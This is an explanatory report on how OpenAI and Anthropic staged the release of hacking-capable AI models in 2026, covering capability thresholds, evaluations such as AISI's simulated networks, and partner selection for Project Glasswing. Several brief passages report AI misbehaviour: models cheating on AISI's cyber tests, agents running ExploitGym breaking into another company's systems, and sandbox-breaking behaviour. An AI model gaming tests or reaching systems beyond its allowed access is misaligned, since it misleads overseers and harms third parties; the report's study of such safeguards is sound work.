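# Iterative deployment of cyber-capable AI models and the role of industry and government partners

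## What iterative deployment means for a model that can hack

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI models, and widening access to each of them, in steps, so that what a developer learns at one step shapes the next. In 2026 the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic applied it to cyber-capable models, which can do substantial parts of the work of finding, exploiting and fixing security flaws in software. These models can help both the people who protect computer systems and the people who break into them. Both companies therefore give their strongest model to a few organisations first and to users who have passed checks later, while the public usually gets a version with tighter restrictions.

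Iterative deployment involves two loops. In the access loop, a developer decides who may use a single model now and who may use it next. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that roughly 50 partners had been using Claude Mythos Preview since April and that about 150 more organisations would now get access to the same model. In the successor loop, a developer observes how people use the current model and how well its safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit misuse) work, then applies the lessons to a stronger model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement that introduced Mythos Preview, describes a plan to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model before releasing Mythos-class models widely.

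*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and then restored limited access. The account is OpenAI's own, and the company offers it as an argument for iterative deployment, but it is still a small, concrete example of what a narrow release can reveal.

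### One flaw, from discovery to repair

The vocabulary of computer security is easiest to learn from a single example, and this one is invented. A small firm makes web-server software that a few thousand online shops use to show product photographs. A visitor's browser requests a photograph by its file name, and the server sends it. The server should send files only from the photograph folder, but the programmer forgot to check for names that lead outside it. Anyone who requests the right name receives the shop's settings file, which contains the administrator's password.

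That missing check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. The flaw does no harm until someone uses an exploit, which is code or a procedure that turns the flaw into actual access or damage. In this case, the exploit is a short script that fetches the settings file, reads the password and logs in. The flaw is also a zero-day as long as the firm doesn't know about it, because the firm has had zero days to fix it.

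Suppose a researcher finds the flaw on 1 March. She follows a practice called coordinated disclosure: she reports the flaw privately to the firm, attaches her script as proof, and agrees to publish nothing until a fix exists or an agreed period has run out. The firm runs the script, confirms the flaw and writes a patch, a one-line change to the code that refuses any name leading outside the folder. It publishes the new version on 20 March. The shops are still exposed that evening, because each has to install the patch and some will take months. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out the flaw from the check the firm added. A shop is safe once it has installed the new version and changed its password, which someone may have stolen before the researcher found the flaw.

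Real cases follow the same course. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6-Cyber found two unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, which an attacker could have used one after the other. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which issued a fix under the catalogue number CVE-2026-15903. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) traced the likely repair to a patch of 25 March, thirteen days before Anthropic announced the discovery. For many flaws that still had no fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters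 computed from the details, which lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

Announcements of patches tend not to mention that users still have to install them. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes, said the maintainers had deployed patches "so that anyone who runs the software is no longer vulnerable", but that is true only of machines that have installed the update.

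### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI first released a model by degrees in 2019, when the worry was fluent text. GPT-2 was a language model that had learned to predict the next word in eight million web pages. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of 14 February, the company kept back the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications": misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. That version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters straight away, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. (Its early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

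OpenAI called this staged release. The term now usually means opening one model to successively larger groups, which only partly describes GPT-2. OpenAI released successively larger versions of the model and made each one public as downloadable weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, explained that the nine months left time for risk analysis between sizes, so that findings from smaller models could inform decisions about larger ones. This was an early form of the successor loop. There was also a modest access loop, in which OpenAI shared the larger versions early with partners, and research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied misuse, detection and bias.

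OpenAI considered their results when deciding whether to release the full GPT-2 model. In November, it reported that people in a Cornell survey gave the 355-million-parameter version's text a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Other findings weighed against release. The Middlebury group showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for a detector used alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

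That last finding may not prove much. Solaiman and colleagues had monitored public forums, and they conceded that state-level groups are harder to observe. OpenAI also did not control the supply for long. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A quiet nine months could mean that the staged release worked, that the model was never very dangerous, or that the people misusing it avoided detection.

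People disagree about whether the GPT-2 release was an example of iterative deployment. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI had moved in May from withholding the model to staged release, and that some researchers saw a smart precaution while others saw a publicity stunt. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later treated GPT-2 as a product of the company's older thinking, in which powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump and every early system called for outsized caution. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI who had helped plan the release, objected that it was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because the company released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step (Fortune, 2025). His description fits the nine-month release as a whole better than the February announcement, which set out no sequence of model sizes. The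 announcement did, however, call the decision an experiment and promise a public discussion in six months.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology and put rules in place. It also argued that developers gain experience with less powerful systems and avoid having only one chance to get things right. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and harms shifted, and it included empowering malicious actors among those harms.

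### Why hacking ability strains the method

Iterative deployment works best when the next model resembles the last one. GPT-2's two largest versions met that condition, differing by 0.19 points on the Cornell measure, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview did not. According to figures from Anthropic that Willison reproduces, Opus 4.6 turned vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times when Anthropic re-ran the experiment. Anthropic ran both tests itself, and Firefox's makers had already patched the flaws, so the numbers do not measure success against up-to-date browsers. Still, a developer could have learned little from the weaker model, since even a complete record of how people misused Opus 4.6 would have contained hardly any successful exploit-writing.

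OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Some lessons should transfer better than others. Security staff and criminals will probably each make much the same requests of a stronger model as of a weaker one, so a developer can use the weaker model to learn which harmless requests its filters wrongly block. Anthropic's plan to refine safeguards on an Opus model is a reasonable bet that this kind of lesson will transfer, but it helps much less in predicting what a stronger model will be able to do once a request gets past the filters.

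Mistakes also last longer, because an exploit works on every machine that still has the flaw, whereas a fake news article does damage when people believe it. The developer can close the account of the user who obtained the exploit but cannot recall copies of it. If the web-server script had leaked on 2 March, attackers could have used it for eighteen days before a patch existed, and then against each shop until it installed the patch. A developer that waits to learn about exploits from misuse will learn from attacks that have already harmed people. This is a strong reason to start with users who will report the flaws they find.

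Most security skills are dual use, meaning they serve both defence and attack. A script that a researcher uses to convince a firm that a flaw is real can also be used to rob a shop, and its text doesn't reveal which purpose the person asking for it has in mind. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic gave this as the reason its generally available models block most cyber work, including, it acknowledges, some harmless secure coding. Refusing such requests stops researchers as well as attackers, unless the developer knows something about who is asking and whose systems are at stake. Developers have come to stage the release of cyber-capable models mainly by user, rather than by model size as with GPT-2.

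### The choices open to a developer

A developer can withhold a finished model, and OpenAI came close to doing so with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the company's 7 August statement that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework for dangerous capabilities. It also reported OpenAI's decision to expand testing and pause internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the critical level: given suitable tools and access, Astra can find zero-days in a wide range of well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without step-by-step human direction. Withholding a model like this keeps attackers from using it to write exploits, but it also keeps defenders from using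 it, and GPT-2 showed how soon others may build their own. As a middle course, OpenAI has suggested releasing a model's outputs but not the model itself. A company could scan important software with an unreleased model and share only the reports and patches.

Release to partners comes next. Anthropic chose it for Mythos Preview to provide differential access, which means shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would similarly limit that model's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. A developer with few users can watch them closely and withdraw access quickly, but it gets feedback only from the users it picked. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral third party choose the early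 recipients of staged releases, partly so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

A wider option is trusted access, in which the developer loosens restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as TestingCatalog reported. By April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) was extending the programme to thousands of individual defenders and naming iterative deployment as one of its principles. Approved users may still have to wait for some models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* described a limited first rollout of that more permissive model, and Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing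 alarm*, reported the same caution in November over GPT-6 Cyber. A specialised cyber model also need not be a stronger one. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber chiefly as a more permissive relative of GPT-5.5, without a significant increase in hacking ability. A developer can therefore widen access by loosening a model's restrictions as well as by approving more users.

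General release with safeguards makes a model available to everyone and relies on its refusals and on classifiers, which are separate automated checks that flag or block requests and answers. Anthropic did this with its Fable models. The first came two months after Mythos Preview, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* described it as an attempt to bring Mythos's abilities to the wider market while blocking cybersecurity tasks. A developer can also give a narrower group fuller access to the same system. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model; when Fable's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it, while approved organisations can put the request to Mythos.

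A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. Anyone can then copy the model and retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer permanently loses control over access. An accidental leak has the same effect. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A staged release of a cyber-capable model therefore depends on keeping the weights secure.

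The main releases of 2026, with the users each one reached first:

| Date (2026) | Model | First recipients | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex, with Trusted Access for Cyber | For trusted cyber access: users who passed identity and trust checks | TestingCatalog |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | 11 outside launch partners and over 40 further organisations | Anthropic |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | Help Net Security |
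| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Participants in a limited preview | OpenAI |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | General market, with blocks on cybersecurity tasks | Hindustan Times |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Trusted customer partners, then approved defenders | OpenAI |
| 1 September (announcement) | Astra's most advanced cyber features | A small group of testers | Axios |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | A small number of approved customers | Shao |
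| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | General public, with safeguards | Help Net Security |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations | Help Net Security |

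## How developers and testers measure hacking ability before release

A developer choosing between these options has to know what its model can do. OpenAI has published its rules for assessing this in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three areas in which AI could cause severe harm: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

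### From a test score to a release decision

OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a dangerous level. To learn how much a determined attacker could do with the model, its staff test a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software they have. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deeper study by human experts or outside testers. The scores alone don't determine its decision, because the panel also considers how good the tests were.

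If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI writes a second report on how the model could cause severe harm and how well its safeguards block each route. The panel then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. A major change in how people can use the model, such as publishing its weights, can send it through the process again, so approval for a narrow release does not necessarily cover a wide one.

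The framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. Both refer to "hardened" targets, which are systems whose owners have removed the easy ways to break in. A model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

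A model with access to tools is Critical if it can identify and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across "many hardened real-world critical systems" "without human intervention". It is also Critical if, told only the general goal, it can invent a new way to attack hardened targets and carry out the whole attack.

Roughly, a High model lets attackers do much more of what they already do, while a Critical model creates a new kind of threat. A High model might find the missing check in the hypothetical web-server software and then steal from a thousand shops without human help. An attacker could tell a Critical model to break into a well-defended bank's systems and give it no further help.

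Before OpenAI releases a High model to outsiders, it must have strong safeguards against misuse. It must also protect the weights from theft, and guard against the model acting on its own before using it widely inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development. The 2025 text also required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company had specified Critical-level safeguards. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra in August 2026 met that requirement only if the company had specified those safeguards by then.

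OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI dates the first model it "treated as High" to February 2026, the month it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI can treat a model as High and start on safeguards before formally determining that it is High, so the phrase doesn't establish which model was the first to be found High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model that preceded Astra, as High. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber the same rating on 10 August, Astra became the first Critical model on 1 September, and GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November.

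Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI acknowledges that the two companies' reports on capabilities and safeguards are similar. In its cyber releases, Anthropic has used the term "Mythos-class" for models at or above the level of Claude Mythos Preview. This is convenient for sorting Anthropic's own models, but unlike OpenAI's thresholds, it doesn't give outsiders a list of abilities to check.

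### What the automated tests ask

The simplest automated test is a capture-the-flag exercise. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Marking is easy because the tester only has to check whether the model produced the right text. Axios reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, rates one set of its tasks as expert level. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

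AISI also compares tasks by how long they would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but AISI could not tell by how much, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It did so even with AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate this task length. Testers call such a test saturated, meaning that it can establish a minimum for a model's ability but cannot measure how far the model exceeds it.

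Testers often plant the flaws in these exercises, but ExploitGym uses real ones. The tester gives the model a known vulnerability to turn into a working exploit, with common protections on in some versions of the task and off in others. *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the test, reports that Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 for 120, and that some attempts succeeded even against widely used defences. A harder test, ExploitBench, uses flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, leaves more of the engine's protections on and gives the model less information about the flaw.

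Both tests measure how well a model writes exploits much more than how well it finds flaws. OpenAI tests discovery separately by giving a model the code of an open-source project and grading its vulnerability report. The grade therefore depends on both finding a flaw and describing it well, and the quality of the description matters to a software maintainer but not to an attacker. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on one version of this test, which OpenAI attributed to the specialised model's shorter and less detailed reports.

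### The 32-step attack

An exploit usually gets an attacker into one machine, and taking over a company's network takes many more steps. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In the April tests, AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The table combines AISI's reports with figures from OpenAI's product page *Daybreak*.

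| Model | Complete attacks | Average progress | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 steps | AISI, April |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 steps | AISI, April |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given | AISI, May |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given | AISI, May |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | not given | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | not given | OpenAI |

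GPT-5.5 appears twice because the published figures disagree. AISI published a separate evaluation of GPT-5.5 shortly before its May report, so OpenAI may be quoting the earlier result, but neither organisation explains the difference. The difference matters little, because a model that succeeds one time in four on average would score 2 of 10 about 28% of the time and 3 of 10 about 25% of the time. For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Sol's seven successes do not establish that it is better than the newer Mythos Preview, which had six.

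AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on its second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. The first version never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic was still improving the model under the same name, so a test result can be out of date within weeks even if the developer hasn't announced a new model.

The Last Ones is also an easy target. The attacker starts with access to the network, faces no security staff or defensive software, and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it access to their networks, but could not tell from the test whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

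### How OpenAI judged Astra

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that Astra's training data might have included some of the test questions or their answers. OpenAI therefore assembled a replacement set of 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. All these results came from the version available to approved defenders, which has looser restrictions than the default.

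OpenAI's announcement doesn't give Astra's success rate on the new flaws, but a company blog post, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports it as 39.0%. This is probably an average over several attempts, since one attempt at each of the 20 flaws would give a multiple of 5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the fall from 100% to 39% does not show that Astra had memorised most of the old answers. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence of hacking ability because both models faced the same 20 flaws, though it would be weaker evidence if Astra's training data ran late enough to include some of them.

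OpenAI then had experts lead attempts to hack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system with Astra. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical based on the tests and the experts' work.

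Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, worked with OpenAI on a separate evaluation and reached a more modest conclusion. Its main test, FrontierCyber, uses real software and devices with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular groups the challenges by expected difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, so Irregular's ratings evidently did not match how difficult the challenges were for Astra. Neither model solved any in the top group, Elite. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

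This is hard to reconcile with a Critical rating, which concerns hardened targets. Part of the gap may come from the set-up. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so the browser flaw Astra found in that test would not have been enough for a full takeover. In OpenAI's test, Astra got through the sandbox. OpenAI's experts may also have picked more promising targets or steered the model, and the more they steered it, the weaker their results are as evidence of what Astra can do "without human intervention". The announcement describes success against one browser and one operating system, whereas the definition requires "many" systems. The published evidence supports the weaker claim that Astra can break some hardened software. Still, the rating is meant to trigger safeguards, and waiting for more evidence after results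 like these would have been reckless.

Three months later, AISI's tests provided stronger evidence for the other Critical condition, devising novel attacks when given only a goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The network has up-to-date protections, such as encrypted internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks, and AISI did not deliberately build in a route through it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave the models only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research department's systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that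 GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten The Last Ones seven times in ten, never solved it.

AISI had intended the models in these runs to break into the outer machines first, but a mistake in the network's set-up let them reach protected internal services directly, although they still had no passwords. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. The lack of monitoring matters because Irregular found almost no change in evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, with Astra scoring 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, said the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's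 *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reported his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Zero Energy clearly separated Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the strongest models saturated it the first time it was used. The two Astra models now differ on it only in speed and price. According to Help Net Security, the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

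### GPT-6 Cyber and the problem of comparing scores

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained further for security work. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). noze gives Astra's score as 42.4%. If all three figures come from the same set-up, the general-purpose Astra beat the older specialist by about 10 points, and specialised training added about 6 more. A developer that restricts only its specialised cyber models would therefore leave much of the increase in ability unrestricted.

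A change in test set-up can make scores on the same benchmark incomparable, as happened with ExploitGym. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported a score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, yet it now gives GPT-5.6-Cyber's score as 32.1%. The August post says OpenAI rebuilt the test in a more secure environment after agents running ExploitGym broke into another company's systems, which probably explains the lower figure.

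Refusals can also distort comparisons. On another of OpenAI's tests, RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and Astra completed none because it refused them all, so Astra's score reflects its restrictions rather than its skill. A test on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, gives a fairer comparison. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 kernel vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system. OpenAI also claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, notes that the company was citing internal tests.

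OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the same rating as Astra. Critical is the highest level, so any model at least as capable as Astra would get the same rating. OpenAI can still use the framework to determine that a model needs the strictest safeguards, but not to record how far the model exceeds the Critical threshold.

### Bigger budgets and homemade exams

Pre-release tests give a model a fixed budget of tokens or turns, which its users may later exceed. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. The budget can also change how models compare. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench under OpenAI's usual limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. Better supporting software or a person steering the model can raise scores further. The framework therefore treats any single round of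 testing as a lower bound on what people may eventually get out of a model, and it commits OpenAI to reassess when methods improve. Median costs for a run at Zero Energy were a few hundred dollars or less, so many attackers could afford to try for longer than the testers did.

Tests can also overstate a model's hacking ability. In a July summary, AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer gets credit for an attack it did not carry out, so testers have to read the records of its attempts as well as count its successes.

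Developers also have a stake in the results. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, built several of the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. A low rating would let it sell a model sooner and with fewer restrictions, while a high one is good publicity. Its framework provides for independent testing only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. Irregular's evaluation is a useful check because its conclusion differs from OpenAI's, although Irregular did the work with OpenAI's cooperation. AISI has no model to sell, but its Zero Energy results came out three months after OpenAI had rated Astra and decided that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

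OpenAI could publish the replacement test it built for Astra, since the 20 flaws in it were already public. Outside researchers could then repeat the experiment and check OpenAI's judgement more easily. But the test would be available as training data for the next model, and OpenAI would soon have to build a new one with 20 other flaws.

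## Choosing the first recipients in Anthropic's Project Glasswing

When tests show that a model could do serious damage in the wrong hands, a developer that still wants defenders to use it must decide which ones get access first. A defender needs both good intentions and the ability to act on what the model finds. A company that runs other firms' software often can't do this, because only the maker can change the code. If a defender's security is poor, an attacker may steal its login details and use the model too. But every defender the developer turns away stays exposed to attackers who build or steal a similar model.

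### The differential access framework

A 2025 framework for differential access offers a procedure for making this decision. It gives developers three approaches, ranging from open to closed. Under "promote access", a developer spreads a low-risk capability as widely as it can, for instance by publishing the model or offering defenders financial incentives to adopt it. Under "manage access", it checks who its users are and gives some groups more freedom than others. Under "deny by default", it admits a few carefully vetted defenders and monitors them continuously. In the most extreme version, only the developer and governments can use the model. The framework's general rule is that developers should look for ways to favour defenders whichever approach they take.

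The developer starts by assessing the model's capability as a proxy for risk, because a full risk assessment would have to predict how a release would change the balance between attack and defence, which nobody can do reliably. The framework uses a scale from AISI that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). Level 3 corresponds to a practitioner with three to ten years' experience. A model that scores 2 in one area of hacking and 5 in another counts as a 5.

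The developer then assesses each defender's maturity, meaning how well it protects itself and how readily it can use new tools, and its criticality, meaning how much other people depend on it. Generally, the more capable the model, the more mature a defender has to be.

The framework gives priority to "keystone defenders", which are critical and mature, such as cloud providers and the makers of operating systems. It gives the same priority to "low-maturity critical actors", such as many energy and water companies, which need help using the model. "Force multipliers", such as skilled security researchers, come next. Few people depend on them directly, but they find flaws in software that many people use.

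This ranking is in tension with the framework's rule that no defender should get an advanced capability without meeting a baseline of security, because low-maturity organisations are the most likely to miss that baseline. A water company could therefore rank as a priority but receive nothing until someone improves its security or uses the model on its behalf.

Two of the framework's four example schemes could help such a company. In one, which promotes access, a developer gives many startups and established vendors early use of a model to build security products for critical infrastructure. In another, which denies access by default, the model's operator lets almost nobody use it directly but runs simulated attacks for other organisations. The other two manage access for people who can already use the model well. One lets many vetted researchers write exploits under monitoring, and the other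 brings together a small group of keystone defenders to find and fix flaws quickly.

### Three applicants for one model

Suppose a developer has a level 5 model that is especially good at finding and exploiting flaws in operating systems. The developer receives three applications. The first is from a company whose operating system runs on a billion computers, the second is from a hospital with 80 beds and one IT administrator, and the third is from an independent researcher who has reported forty flaws over ten years.

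The operating-system maker is the easy case. It owns the code, so it can fix the flaws the model finds, and a single patch can protect a billion machines. Its staff can tell real flaws from false alarms. The developer therefore has good reason to remove most of the model's restrictions for this company, but it should still monitor the account because foreign intelligence services want access to the company's network.

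The hospital matters a great deal to its patients, but this model would do little for it. Most of the flaws the model found would be in software that the hospital bought and can't change, and the administrator would have no time to check the reports. Anyone who stole the administrator's password would gain an excellent hacking tool. The hospital would benefit more from the operating-system maker's patches, or from a security company that uses the model to protect many hospitals at once. It could also use a less dangerous model to find badly configured machines on its own network.

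The researcher could do useful work with the model immediately, perhaps on software whose makers have no security staff. But the developer can check her identity more easily than her intentions, and no employer supervises her work or secures her laptop. Under deny by default, she would probably have to wait. Under manage access, she might join the middle tier the framework sketches, in which users can write a proof-of-concept exploit to show a flaw is real but can't get a detailed plan for attacking a named target.

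These answers depend on the model. If it were at level 2 and attackers could already download an equally capable one, making the hospital and the researcher wait for access would not protect anyone.

### The April group

Anthropic faced a real version of this choice with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, it said that it did not plan to make the model generally available, and Project Glasswing began as a close match for deny by default. As Anthropic announced, the outside launch partners were:

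- the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft
- the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA
- the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- the bank JPMorganChase
- the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software

More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Almost all the named partners are keystone defenders, and Apple, Google and Microsoft each make an operating system. Anthropic later acknowledged that the first group had underrepresented industries such as power, water and healthcare.

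Partners could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and secure the devices on their networks. They could also use it for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to see how far an intruder would get. Blocking everything that looked like an attack would have prevented much of this work. According to a summary of Anthropic's system card, the company's technical report on the model, classifiers monitored partners' exchanges for misuse but did not block them. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on choosing the right partners. Monitoring might reveal that someone had hijacked a partner's account, but it would not by itself stop the first attack.

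Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, or roughly $2 million per organisation if the first 50 had shared them equally. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to the Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Unlike the credits, maintainers could spend the donations on something other than Anthropic's product. Many needed people more than another way to find flaws. In a comment that Willison quotes, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said he was already spending hours a day on AI-assisted security reports.

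Project Glasswing's requirements for sharing information were loose. Partners were to exchange information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It published a first update on 22 May, halfway to that deadline. The update contained mostly totals and a few examples, because details of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers.

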